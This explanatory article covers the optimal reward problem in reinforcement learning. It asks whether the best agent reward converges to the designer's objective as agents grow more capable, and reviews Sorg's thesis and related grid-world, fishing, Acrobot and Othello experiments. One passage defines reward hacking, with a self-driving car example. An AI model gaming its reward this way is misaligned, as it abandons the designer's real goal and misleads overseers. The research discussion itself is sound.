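# Whether the best reward for an agent converges to its designer's objective as the agent grows more capable

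## How can an agent's reward differ from its designer's objective?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal, called the reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. The obvious choice of reward is one that scores the agent on exactly what its designer wants.

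Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, described small simulated agents that scored higher on the designer's objective when their reward was partly for something else than when it was the objective itself. Later work from the same group traced this advantage to the agents' short learning time, limited foresight and crude picture of the world. If these limits are the cause, the advantage should shrink as agents become more capable, and the best reward might converge to the designer's objective. Capability here means how well an agent can find behaviour that earns high reward. Researchers measure it by planning depth, learning time and model size, among other things.

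### The basic terms

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, used a small simulated world. A bird lives on a grid of nine squares that form three corridors, each with a dead end on the right. A worm sits at one of the dead ends. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at one of the other two. The bird can move one square at a time or try to eat. It can see only where it is, whether it is hungry and whether there is a worm on its own square.

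The bird is the agent and everything outside its control is the environment. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a reward. In the standard textbook account, Sutton and Barto (2018, chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*) define a state as a description of the situation that includes everything about the past that matters for the future. The bird's current view is not a state in this sense. Any dead end the bird has checked since its last meal must be empty, but its current view doesn't show which ones it has checked.

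A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. A reward function attaches a number to what happens, for instance 1 when the bird eats and 0 otherwise. The agent tries to maximise not the next reward but the return, which adds up rewards over time. Usually the sum is discounted:

$$\text{return} = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The bird's $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a worm eaten on the hundredth step from now counts for about 0.37 of a worm eaten on the next one. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the agent's life has no fixed end, and it makes the agent prefer to eat sooner.

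The bird's designer counts the worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps and, unlike the agent, does not discount them. The two therefore count differently even when both care only about worms. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral thesis that is the fullest statement of the theory, Sorg (2011) points out that this mismatch is common. Many people train agents by Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. Q-learning needs discounting to converge in many environments, but its users then judge the result by the undiscounted total.

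### Evaluating and guiding

A reward function can be used to evaluate behaviour, so that the designer can compare agents, and to guide behaviour, since the agent plans and learns by it. Standard practice uses one function for both, and Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) object in *Strong Mitigation* that this "confounds these two roles of rewards, evaluation and guidance". From here on, the designer objective is the measure by which the designer judges behaviour, and the agent reward is the function that the agent maximises.

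When the bird's reward is the same as its designer's objective, so that it is rewarded only for eating, it usually gets stuck. The bird builds a model of its world by counting what followed what, and at every step it works out the best plan under that model. The model treats what the bird sees as the full state of the world, so once the bird has eaten at a dead end, the model predicts food there again. Singh and colleagues found that, across 200 simulated worlds, this bird ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5.

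The best reward they found brought the figure to 408.7. The designer still counts only worms, but this reward gives the bird 0.147 for eating plus a bonus of 0.989 times $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The bonus is zero if that was one step ago and approaches 0.989 as the gap grows. It leads the bird to search the corridors systematically, even though its model of where the food is remains as wrong as before.

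Giving an agent a reward that differs from the designer's objective runs against the usual advice. Sutton and Barto tell designers to use reward to communicate what they want, not how to get it. They would reward a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when that loses the game. Sorg uses nearly the same example to argue the opposite. Wins are rare and come late, so they give a learner little feedback, and a reward for capturing the queen might help it even if the designer doesn't value the capture itself. The two positions are compatible. The danger Sutton and Barto describe is real, but a designer who still judges the program by its wins can detect the problem by counting them.

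### Evolution as the designer

Singh and colleagues (2009) based this separation on biology. Animals work for things that do not feed them. Monkeys will press a bar for the chance to look out of a window, and hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat. In their account, evolution is the designer, and fitness, a stand-in for reproductive success, is the designer's objective. An animal's built-in rewards are the agent's reward, and there is no reason to expect them to match fitness. The best rewards are those that lead a learning animal to the highest expected fitness across the environments it might be born into.

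In one experiment, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food always available in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for each step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Q-learning agents lived for 75,000 steps under each of 3,240 reward functions. The best reward function penalised hunger more when the agent was also thirsty (−0.05) than when it was not (−0.01). Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also had some penalty for thirst. Fitness depended a good deal on the size of that penalty, with a narrow peak where the rewards for being thirsty and not thirsty differed by 0.04. Some reward functions made not being thirsty so attractive that the agent seldom ate.

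A second experiment replaced water with boxes that the agent had to open to get food. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward gave a slightly smaller penalty for opening a box than for doing anything else while hungry, so the agent practised on empty boxes and had learned to open them by the time they held food.

These are toy worlds built to bring the effect out. In the box world, for example, the rate at which boxes close was set so that running between the two would work better than waiting at one. The searches were also coarse, so "best" means the best of the rewards tried. The experiments show that a reward that differs from the designer's objective can work better than the objective itself, but not how often this happens in tasks that weren't designed to produce it.

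### The optimal reward problem

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, carried the idea over from evolution to engineering. They asked whether an artificial agent's goals should be the same as its designer's, and remarked that people seldom ask. Sorg gives the resulting problem in one line, here with slightly simplified symbols:

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(h) \;\middle|\; h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\right]$$

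$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions. $G(R)$ is the agent maximising reward $R$, and $M\langle G(R)\rangle$ is that agent acting in environment $M$. Their interaction produces a history $h$, the full record of what the agent observed and did. $U(h)$ is the designer objective applied to that history. The optimal reward $R^*$ is the candidate with which this agent, in this environment, achieves the highest designer objective on average. The designer could find it by running the agent many times with each candidate and comparing the average scores, though this would take a great deal of computation.

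The optimal reward can never do worse than the designer's objective, so long as the objective is itself one of the candidates, because the maximum over a set is at least as high as the value of any member. This holds for any agent $G$. But the guarantee is about average performance, and it applies only to the true maximum. A designer who estimates scores from a limited number of simulations may pick a candidate that scored well by chance. The guarantee also ignores the computation needed for the search. Bratman and colleagues call it weak mitigation of the agent's limits when a better reward exists, and strong mitigation when it is worth using part of a fixed computing budget to look for one.

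Since $G$, $M$ and $U$ all appear in the formula, changing any of them can change the best reward. Sorg shows how large the change can be, using an agent that can eat either worms or fish. Worms are worth 0.04 to the designer and are easy to get. Fish are worth 1.0, but to catch one the agent must pick up a worm and carry it across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for each lifetime, from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

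| Length of life | Best reward for worms | Best reward for fish |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 12,000 steps | Small and positive | None |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 steps | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
| 26,000 steps and over | Strongly negative | Strongly positive |

In the middle range, the agent has time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it, so the best reward steers it away from fish, the food its designer values 25 times as highly. Sorg also tested rewards that kept the designer's ranking and differed from the objective only by a constant. With the best of these, the agent took up fishing only if it lived at least 40,000 steps.

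### Added rewards and proxy rewards

In all these examples, the designer knows exactly what counts as success and deliberately chooses a reward that differs from it. An added reward is a term the designer adds to the objective to help the agent learn or act. The bird's reward for neglected actions is an exploration bonus, a type of added reward for what is new, rarely tried or uncertain. Another type, potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

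A reward can also differ from the objective because nobody can write the objective down. Sorg gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer penalises crashes and rewards arrival, then finds the car driving on the shoulder because the reward did not penalise that. A reward that stands for the objective but matches it imperfectly is called a proxy reward. Researchers speak of reward hacking when an agent gains reward through behaviour that does not serve the objective, or harms it. Sorg's thesis sets aside the difficulty of writing down the objective and assumes that designers understand their own preferences. Bratman and colleagues likewise distinguish the optimal reward problem, which starts with a known objective, from methods that try to discover the objective. These methods include inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from watching a person act, and preference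 elicitation, which infers one from a person's answers to questions.

The distinction affects what a designer can do when the agent improves. A designer who has added a bonus for neglected actions can count worms with and without it, and drop it when it stops helping. A designer who uses a proxy can't do this, because there is no exact objective to go back to. The never-worse guarantee doesn't carry over to proxies either. If the designer scores the candidates by a proxy, the winner is at least as good as the proxy by the proxy's own measure, but it may be worse by the measure the designer cares about. In practice, one reward can depart from the objective in both ways, for example by adding an exploration bonus to an imperfect score.

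### Three readings of the question

Whether the best reward converges to the objective can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

In its most theoretical form, the question is whether the designer's objective is a good enough reward for an unbounded agent, one that the designer may choose from all possible mappings from histories to actions with no limit on computation. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that it is, and that special rewards have less room to improve on it as the set of available agents grows. The objective may not be the only best reward, since other rewards might lead such an agent to equally good behaviour.

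If the designer searches for the best reward again each time the agent improves, the best rewards may come to resemble the objective, and their advantage over it may shrink, but either can happen without the other. In Sorg's fishing world, as the agent's lifetime grows, the best reward first reverses the designer's ranking and then returns to it. Even at a lifetime of 50,000 steps, the best reward penalizes eating worms, which the designer mildly likes.

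A reward that the designer sets once and never changes can become harmful as the agent improves. Sorg compared two agents, one with the best reward for a life of 25,000 steps and one with the best reward for 26,000. The first agent soon found the worms and kept eating them. The second spent about 12,000 steps learning to fish, and by step 26,000 it had overtaken the first on the designer's measure. Both used the same learning method throughout, so capability here means only learning time. A new search at the longer lifetime would have replaced the first agent's reward, but if that reward is kept, the designer's loss grows the longer the agent runs.

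## What has been shown about an agent with no limits?

The claim that an unbounded agent needs no special reward rests on a short argument, not on experiments. Sorg and colleagues sketched it in 2010, and Sorg restated it in a thesis a year later. They compared the best agents a designer could build, depending on whether the agent had limits and whether the designer was free to choose its reward.

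### Four agents

In this argument, an agent consists of its reward function $R$ and everything else, written $\theta$, including its learning method, planning depth, memory and model of the world. A designer with an ordinary computer can choose $\theta$ only from some limited set $\Theta$. The unbounded set $\bar\Theta$ contains every possible mapping from histories to action probabilities. In each of the four cases below, the designer picks whatever scores highest on the designer objective.

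| | Best agent from the limited set $\Theta$ | Best agent from the unbounded set $\bar\Theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| The reward must be the objective | A | B |
| The designer also chooses the reward | C | D |

As with the choice of reward, having more options never lowers the best score. The limited set lies inside the unbounded one, so B does at least as well as A, and D at least as well as C. The objective is one of the candidate rewards, so C does at least as well as A, and D at least as well as B. Writing $V$ for the expected designer objective:

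$$V_A \le V_B \le V_D \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_A \le V_C \le V_D$$

This ordering doesn't settle how B compares with C. But if B and D tie, everything falls into one line:

$$V_A \le V_C \le V_B = V_D$$

A well-chosen reward can then recover some of what an agent loses through its limits, but it can't make the agent do better than an unbounded agent that has the objective as its reward. Sorg claims that in practice C often does strictly better than A, as it did for the bird.

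### Why the two unbounded agents tie

Agent D has whatever reward its designer chose. Its score depends only on its mapping from histories to actions. The unbounded set contains every such mapping, so a designer who has to use the objective can pick an agent that behaves exactly as D does and gets the same score. B is the best agent available to that designer, so B scores at least as high as D. D also scores at least as high as B by the ordering, so they tie.

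This is close to true by definition, whatever the reward is. If $\theta$ can be any mapping, the designer could reward the agent for walking in circles and pair that reward with a $\theta$ that doesn't depend on it and produces the best behavior under the designer's objective. Every reward would then do as well as the objective itself.

The claim has more content if the unbounded agent must actually maximise its reward. Sorg's one-sentence justification fits this version: an unbounded agent given the designer's objective as its reward is already optimal by that objective, so there is nothing left to gain. The choice of reward matters in this version, because an agent that perfectly maximises a reward for walking in circles will score badly on the designer's objective. Singh and colleagues quote a similar view of evolution from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. In their analysis,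 an agent that fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants, with no separate weight on eating or sex.

The 2010 paper was more tentative than the thesis, offering the tie only as a conjecture. It has six agents because it adds a column for designers who don't optimise $\theta$ at all. Sorg and colleagues conjecture "no performance difference between E and F", where E is the best *bounded* agent with its best reward and F is the best unbounded agent. Their reason is that unbounded agents can maximise the objective directly. That reason fits C and F in their lettering, the two unbounded agents, so the E looks like a slip for C.

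Taken literally, the conjecture would mean that a good reward can make up for any limit, but the paper's own results count against this. In a longer run of the bird's world, the bird with the best reward found ate 0.0745 worms per step, while an agent that tracked which dead ends it had already checked ate 0.1153. The thesis drops the extra column, changes the agents' letters, and states outright that the two unbounded agents tie.

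### What the tie leaves open

The designer's objective is a sufficient reward for an unbounded agent, but it isn't the only one. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, and adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't either, as long as the agent can't affect how long it lives. Potential-based shaping gives many more equally good rewards, as a later section explains. Sorg also describes a reward that is 0 when the agent takes the action a chosen policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. If the chosen policy is the best one, this reward is also optimal, although it doesn't refer to worms or anything else the designer cares about.

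Many different rewards are therefore equally good for an unbounded agent. If a designer searched for the best reward for a very strong agent and found one that looked nothing like the objective, that would not refute the theory, which predicts that the objective would have done just as well.

The tie also leaves open how quickly the benefit of a special reward shrinks. Sorg and colleagues expected it to shrink as the set of available agents grows, but the ordering supports something weaker. The benefit is $V_C - V_A$, and since $V_C$ can't exceed $V_B$,

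$$V_C - V_A \;\le\; V_B - V_A$$

The right-hand side is a ceiling on the benefit. It equals how far the ordinary bounded agent falls short of the best possible one. As the designer gets more agents to choose from, $V_A$ never falls, so the ceiling never rises. The benefit can still go up or down. Suppose the best possible score is 100. With a very weak set of agents, the objective might give 10 and the best reward 15. With a better set the scores might be 20 and 80, and with no limits both are 100. The benefit goes from 5 to 60 to 0 while the ceiling goes from 90 to 80 to 0. An agent too weak to make use of any reward gains nothing from a better one. When Sorg and colleagues varied how far an agent could plan ahead, the benefit rose before it fell. The ceiling needn't fall smoothly. It could stay at 80 until the designer gets access to one particular agent, and then drop to 0.

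Every agent in the table has a reward that suits it, and none has a reward that the designer chose for a weaker agent and left in place. The argument therefore does not show that an old reward will keep working as an agent grows more capable. The fishing agent's 25,000-step reward shows that an old reward can become harmful when the agent simply has more time.

### The premises

The designer has to know the objective and be able to write it down. Sorg uses a result from decision theory that, under mild conditions, a person's preferences between histories can be represented by a number for each history. To compare rewards, Sorg also assumes that the agent can observe everything the objective depends on. If it can't, the designer can still judge the agent by the objective, but the agent can't compute the objective as its own reward.

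The version of the tie for agents that maximise their reward also requires them to add it up as the designer does. Suppose an agent must choose between one worm now and two worms on the hundredth step. With the bird's discount of 0.99, the two later worms are together worth about 0.74 of a worm now, so a perfect maximiser takes the single worm. A designer who simply counts worms would prefer two. The agent would choose the two worms if the reward for each were 1.5, so even a perfect planner can do better with a different reward if its discounting doesn't match the designer's measure.

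The tie assumes an unbounded agent, which makes the best choice from its first step. Learning the best behaviour eventually isn't enough. Singh and colleagues accept that a Q-learner with enough time, a stable environment and an adequate description of its state could reach a fitness-maximising policy from a simple fitness reward. But fitness is measured over the agent's whole life, including the time spent learning, and they expect it to depend more on how fast the agent learns than on the policy it finally reaches.

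The environment must also respond only to what the agent does. In Sorg's formal definition, the next observation depends on the history and the latest action, not on the reward function. The argument for the tie relies on this when it replaces D with an agent that behaves the same but has a different reward. If an opponent could see the agent's reward and react to it, the two agents might get different scores, and strategic situations of this kind produce counterexamples. Sorg's experiments with the board game Othello avoid the problem by fixing the opponent's strategy, and the thesis leaves the case of several adapting agents to future work.

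### Knowing the environment and learning it

The best mapping also depends on what the designer is unsure about. If only one environment is possible, the best mapping has the facts about it built in. An agent using it can go straight to food that never moves, because the designer picked the mapping for that environment. If the agent might face any of several environments, Sorg treats them as a single environment that starts with a random draw. The best mapping is then the one that scores highest on average, and an agent using it may need time to find out which environment it is in.

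An agent that does this perfectly is Bayes-optimal. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each environment it might be in, and updates these probabilities as it observes more. When it plans, it accounts for what it will learn and how that will change its later choices.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) illustrates this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each meal gives a reward of 21. A nearby bush is better with probability 0.1, and going to look gives a reward of −5. Suppose that each meal gives 63 at a good bush and nothing at an empty one, and that the trip back also gives −5. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying on the weed forever is worth 2,100. Going to look, and returning if the bush is empty, is worth about 2,448, so the caterpillar should explore. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 210 and looking only about 186, so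 it should stay.

The caterpillar's expected return already includes the value of what it might learn, because its plan covers what it would do with the information. The calculation therefore adds no exploration bonus, and a bonus large enough to change the decision at a discount of 0.9 would make the caterpillar worse off. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a Bayes-optimal learner explores only when this raises its expected return, so it may never discover the best behaviour for its environment. A caterpillar that knew where the good food was would do better on average. The tie holds in both cases, because each caterpillar does as well as possible with what it knows.

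Practical learners need bonuses because they don't plan this way. In simplified notation, a Bayes-optimal agent in state $s$ with beliefs $b$ values an action $a$ by

$$Q(s,b,a) = R(s,b,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,b,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',b',a')$$

where $T$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ and $b'$ is what the agent will believe once it gets there. The number of possible beliefs is usually enormous, so Sorg studied a shortcut that keeps $b$ in place of $b'$. The agent still updates its beliefs after each real step, but its plans assume that it will never learn anything more. A caterpillar using this shortcut would treat the bush as paying the average, 6.3 a meal, and would never leave the weed. Sorg's remedy is a bonus for actions whose effects the agent is unsure about. At a suitable size, it guarantees with high probability that the agent acts close to optimally on all but a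 limited number of steps.

How much the bonus helps depends on how much the agent has to learn. Sorg tested it for 1,000 steps in a five-state world where the largest payoff is at the far end of a chain. When the agent had to learn the effect of each action in each state separately, the bonus raised its average total from 3,078 to 3,465. When it only had to learn how often its actions would slip, the bonus raised the total from 3,642 to 3,645, a difference well within the noise. An agent that knew this world completely would expect a total of about 3,677.

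Training can also produce exploration without a bonus for exploring. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a small language model to choose between three slot machines with unknown odds, and rewarded it only for payouts. New machines replaced the old ones after 30 rounds on average. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and full knowledge of the odds scores 1, the model scored 0.70, and Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, scored 0.61. The model's score fell to 0.04 when the machines changed after every round, and to −0.05 when the model could remember only a very short stretch of play. In both conditions, an agent gains nothing from exploring because it can't use what it finds.

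This matches the theory only loosely. The model learned from records of random play, so the researchers had supplied the exploration during training. It also kept exploring the slot machines when they trained it to value only the current round, which planning for future information can't explain. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that its choices were random in a way that resembled Thompson sampling. In a harder grid game, the same change cut the score from 0.67 to 0.41, so looking ahead seemed to matter there.

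### Why give a bounded agent a reward at all?

Nobody can build the unbounded agents in the table for any environment of interest. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, had already argued that this makes them a poor standard for artificial intelligence. They call an agent perfectly rational if it is the best of all possible functions from observations to actions, which is essentially what B and D are. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it would lose on time long before it did. Russell and Subramanian proposed to look instead for the best program that a given machine can run:

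$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments and $V$ is the average score by the designer's measure. Such an agent is called bounded-optimal. The search is over programs, and the best one need not contain a reward or any other representation of the designer's goal.

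If a bounded agent does badly when it pursues the objective, the designer could look for a better program instead of a better reward, which raises a difficulty for the idea of an optimal reward. Sorg concedes that the best program will do at least as well as the best reward-maximising agent, because the set of programs is larger. Sorg still gives several reasons to build the agent around a reward.

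One is that, in principle, the designer loses nothing. Suppose the designer would like the agent to give each action $a$ in situation $o$ the score $C(o,a)$. An agent that plans without a depth limit, using a model $T$, will arrive at exactly these scores if its reward is

$$R(o,a) = C(o,a) - \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\,\max_{a'} C(o',a')$$

The subtracted term cancels what planning adds, even if the model is completely wrong. Sorg extends this result to agents with limited planning depth and to behaviour that depends on the whole history. If the designer can choose any reward, a good one can make up for any of these limits. But the designer has to know good scores already and build them into the reward function, because the agent can't work them out itself.

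The designer can also use the reward to choose how much to leave to the agent. A reward of 1 for reaching a goal specifies only what to achieve, while the reward that penalises every departure from a fixed policy specifies each step. Sorg expects less limited agents to do better with rewards that specify only the goal.

Sorg also argues that rewards carry over well to new environments, because the agent works out how to earn them in each one. The evidence comes from two small worlds, one where the agent can't tell two dark squares apart and one where a fan blows it off course. The same reward worked in both. It gave 0.25 for eating, a little for rarely tried actions, and a heavy penalty for situations that the agent's model predicted badly. The agent ate 0.0896 and 0.0801 worms per step with this reward, compared with 0.0138 and 0.0335 with the objective alone. The two worlds are alike in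 most respects, and Sorg calls the result preliminary.

These arguments leave out the computation that the reward function itself uses. Sorg notes that a designer could move all of an agent's computation into its reward function, which usually runs on the same machine, and leaves it to later work to account for this. Until someone does, comparisons between a bounded agent with a special reward and one with the plain objective may involve unequal resources.

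## Does the best reward move towards the objective as limits are lifted?

The tie between unbounded agents concerns only the end point. As limits are lifted, the gain from a special reward could shrink to zero, and the reward itself could come to resemble the objective. The gain does disappear in several experiments that relax one limit at a time, but there is much less evidence that the reward converges to the objective.

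### Planning further ahead

The cleanest test uses the bird again, this time with the worm always in view. Sorg and colleagues limited only how far ahead it could plan. A bird with planning depth $H$ gives each action $a$ in situation $o$ the score

$$Q_H(o,a) = \sum_{o'} \hat{T}(o' \mid o,a)\left[R(o,a,o') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{H-1}(o',a')\right], \qquad Q_0 = 0$$

and takes the action with the highest score. Here $\hat{T}$ is its learned model. At depth 0 every score is zero, so the bird moves at random. At depth 1 it considers only the reward for its next action. From the farthest square, it needs a depth of 8 before eating appears anywhere in its plan. A shallower bird that is rewarded only for eating has no reason to prefer one action to another when the worm is too far away, and wanders at random until it gets close enough.

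The candidate rewards were weighted sums of the reward for eating and the bonus for neglected actions. For each depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights in runs of 10,000 steps. They then compared the best reward they found with the plain objective over 200 trials of 200,000 steps each. The designer cares only about the long-run average number of worms eaten per step, so helping the agent learn faster adds almost nothing to a reward's score.

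At planning depth 0, the best reward gave no gain over the plain objective, because the bird ignores its reward. The gain peaked at intermediate depths, where the bonus turned random wandering into a systematic search. From depth 8 it was zero again, because the plain objective already produces the best possible behaviour, about one worm every 6.3 steps by a count of the moves. At some depths, the bird with the best reward ate at least as much as a bird that planned two steps further with the plain objective. With five actions available, planning two more steps means considering 25 times as many action sequences, so a good reward can replace a lot of computation.

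Sorg and colleagues suggest that the same rise and fall might appear with other limits and in other environments. The theory predicts the fall. A second test shows that the rise depends partly on which rewards the designer can choose from. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis used a bird whose moves sometimes failed and an algorithm that kept adjusting its reward during its life. They counted depth differently, so even their depth-0 bird acted on the immediate reward. When the algorithm could adjust only a few weights, mostly on recency bonuses, birds with a depth below 3 never reached the best possible score, and the depth-0 bird did poorly.

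When the reward could take any value for each combination of situation and action, birds at every planning depth approached the best possible score, as the earlier result on unrestricted rewards predicts. Birds with the plain objective did worse the less they planned, so the gain from using the unrestricted reward instead was largest for the most limited bird and shrank as depth increased. With either kind of reward, the gain disappeared at depth 6 because the worm is never more than six steps away.

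Bratman and colleagues counted the computation spent finding the reward, which neither of these experiments did. In a similar world of 15 squares, one agent used all its computing time to plan with the plain objective, while another split its time between planning and learning a better reward. The agent that learned a reward did better when each decision had less than about 0.22 milliseconds, even though it planned less deeply. With more time, the plain objective did better, and at depth 11 it was optimal. A special reward can therefore stop being worth computing while it still offers some gain, because the designer already has the objective.

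### What happens to the reward itself

For the first of these experiments, Sorg and colleagues published how much the bird ate at each depth but not the weights of the best rewards, so the results can't show whether those rewards came to resemble the objective. In the fishing world, which Sorg calls Fish-or-Bait, the limit is learning time. This experiment gives better evidence because Sorg recorded the best reward at each length of life.

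In the fishing example, the designer ranks fish above worms, which serve as bait. The best reward reverses that ranking for lives of about 12,000 to 25,000 steps and restores it from 26,000. The change is abrupt because the agent has two quite different ways to live, eating the bait or fishing with it. Once lives are long enough for fishing to do better, the best reward switches from discouraging fishing to encouraging it.

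The gain also changes unevenly. Sorg averaged 200 runs at each lifetime and compared the best reward with the plain objective shifted by the best constant. Up to 25,000 steps, both agents did best by eating bait, and the gain was small. It then rose sharply because the agent with the best reward started fishing at 26,000 steps, while the other started only near 40,000. Over this range, making the agent more capable by giving it more time to learn increased the gain from the best reward.

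From 40,000 steps on, the gain stayed at about 450, the value of 450 fish. This looks like a head start rather than a lasting difference in skill. Averaged over the agent's life, the gain was about 0.011 per step at 40,000 steps and 0.009 at 50,000. If the gain stays constant, this average will approach zero as lives get longer. The special reward would then become irrelevant to a designer who measures the average per step, but one who measures the total would still want the extra 450.

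The lifetime at which fishing becomes worthwhile also depends on the agent's other settings. The agent normally takes a random action one time in ten. When Sorg made random actions more frequent, the best reward didn't switch to fish until lifetimes were longer, because the agent was more likely to eat the worm by accident while carrying it across the grid.

The penalty on bait remains even at 50,000 steps. Sorg's explanation is that it keeps the agent from being distracted while it learns to fish. This suggests why the best reward need not come to resemble the objective. Given enough time, any reward that makes fishing the better plan should lead to the same behaviour. These rewards then differ mainly in how quickly the agent learns, and there is no reason to expect the fastest one to resemble the objective. As lives get longer, learning speed also has less effect on the average score, so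 the choice among these rewards matters less.

In another experiment, the best reward stayed the same. Acrobot is a standard test problem in which an agent swings up a two-jointed arm by applying force only at the elbow. Sorg and colleagues chose it partly because they hadn't designed it themselves. The designer wants the tip of the arm above a certain line in as few steps as possible, over 50 attempts. The agent is a Q-learner that divides each joint angle and speed into bins, and Sorg and colleagues varied the number of bins from 2 to 12.

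With two bins per dimension, the agent's representation of the arm was too coarse for any reward to help. With more bins, a reward other than the plain objective always helped, and the best one was always roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1. The plain objective gives −1 for every step, whatever the height, and adding bins did not bring the best reward any closer to it. This is probably because the height reward compensates for slow learning, which extra bins don't fix. From many starting points, improving the reward also raised the score more than adding bins did.

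### Lifting one limit and leaving another

The bird that can't see the worm from a distance is a more extreme case. It plans without a depth limit, so the plain objective should work perfectly for it if only planning mattered. Sorg and colleagues measured the following averages over 200 trials of 200,000 steps.

| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Unlimited planning, rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 |
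| Random movement | 0.0060 |
| Unlimited planning, best reward found | 0.0745 |
| Unbounded agent that tracks where the worm can be | 0.1153 |

With the plain objective, the unlimited planner did about 700 times worse than an agent that moved at random, because its wrong model led it to keep returning to where it had last eaten. The best reward closed about 65% of the performance gap between an agent given the plain objective and the unbounded agent.

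Sorg and colleagues later varied the planning depth in this version of the world too. With the plain objective, every bird that planned did worse than the bird that didn't. Letting the algorithm adjust the reward helped a little at depth 0 and much more for the birds that planned. Lifting the limit on planning therefore made the plain objective work worse and the special reward more valuable, the opposite of what happened when the bird could see the worm.

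In another experiment, the birds had a fixed model that left out the walls between the corridors. With a fully flexible reward, birds at all planning depths eventually reached the best possible score, but they took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. The deeper planners learned more slowly, and the bird that ignored the model learned fastest. An agent that relies more on a wrong model is misled more, so its reward has more to correct.

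The Dark Room world has two dark squares that the bird can't tell apart, in the middle of the grid between the two corners where worms appear. With the plain objective, the bird keeps entering the room and leaving on the side it came in, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. With a penalty for situations that the model predicts badly, the bird learns to take the long way round. It then eats 0.0895 worms per step, very close to the 0.0903 that Sorg gives for the best agent that avoids the room.

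An agent without the bird's limits would probably walk straight through the room, since it could keep track of which square it was on. The best reward for the limited bird therefore leads it away from ideal behaviour. If a designer gave the bird a better memory and kept Sorg's penalty, the penalty would mostly disappear, because it measures the model's recent errors and stays close to zero where the model is right. A fixed penalty for entering the room would keep sending the bird the long way round, even though it no longer needed to avoid the room.

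Bratman and colleagues found something similar when they included the computation needed to learn a reward. In a larger foraging world, when the agents had a correct model, the plain objective overtook the learned rewards at about 8 milliseconds per decision. When the agents had to learn the model from experience, the learned rewards did better at every time budget tested. The same was true in a version with dark rooms. Extra computing time helped these agents plan but couldn't make up for what they didn't yet know about the world, and the learned rewards encouraged them to learn about it.

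### Othello

In large problems an agent can't consider every possible future, so it samples some of them, which adds another source of error. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, asked which rewards help such an agent. One option is potential-based shaping, which adds to the reward the discounted change in a score assigned to states. Along any simulated future, these changes cancel out except at the two ends, so shaping can only alter how the agent rates the state where the simulation stops. A more general reward can alter how the agent rates every step along the way.

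If an agent's only limit is that it doesn't look far enough ahead, shaping is enough, because the score of the last state can include the value of everything that would have followed. But sampling errors arise throughout the simulated future. In small mazes with pits, agents with general rewards behaved near-optimally at every depth tested, while shaping helped less when the agent looked 15 steps ahead than when it looked 5.

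Sorg then tried both kinds of reward in Othello, a board game with about $10^{28}$ positions. For each move, the agent simulated 100 continuations. Its opponent planned the same way and to the same depth, with a reward only for the result, so before any learning each side won about half the points. The special rewards assigned a weight to each of the 64 squares, and the agent adjusted these weights over 50,000 games.

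| Moves simulated ahead | General reward compared with shaping |
|---|---|
| 2 | No better |
| 16 | Better |
| 32 | No significant difference between the best of each |

At all three depths, both kinds of reward improved on the plain objective. A typical game lasts close to 60 turns, so even an agent that looked about half a game ahead gained from a reward that differed from the objective. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the number of simulations stayed at 100 while each one became longer and less reliable. Sorg suspects that at 32 moves the errors were too large for either kind of reward to correct, and expects the difference between the two kinds to return with more simulations.

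The scores at different depths aren't directly comparable, because the opponent changed too. Against the opponent that looked two moves ahead, the agent that looked 16 moves ahead with a general reward scored 0.94 out of 1. An agent that looked only two moves ahead, using position scores learned by playing both sides, scored 0.88.

Bratman and colleagues returned to Othello to account for the time spent learning the reward. At the largest settings, agents that learned a reward took nearly twice as long per move as agents that only planned. The agents that learned a reward still played better when both kinds had the same amount of time.

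Othello is by far the largest of these games and grid worlds. Most of the others have between nine and 36 squares, and the researchers designed them to expose a particular limit. The experiments show that the gain can shrink, grow or persist as one limit is lifted, but they don't show which usually happens in practice. Comparisons between language models of different sizes, covered later, come closer to testing that.

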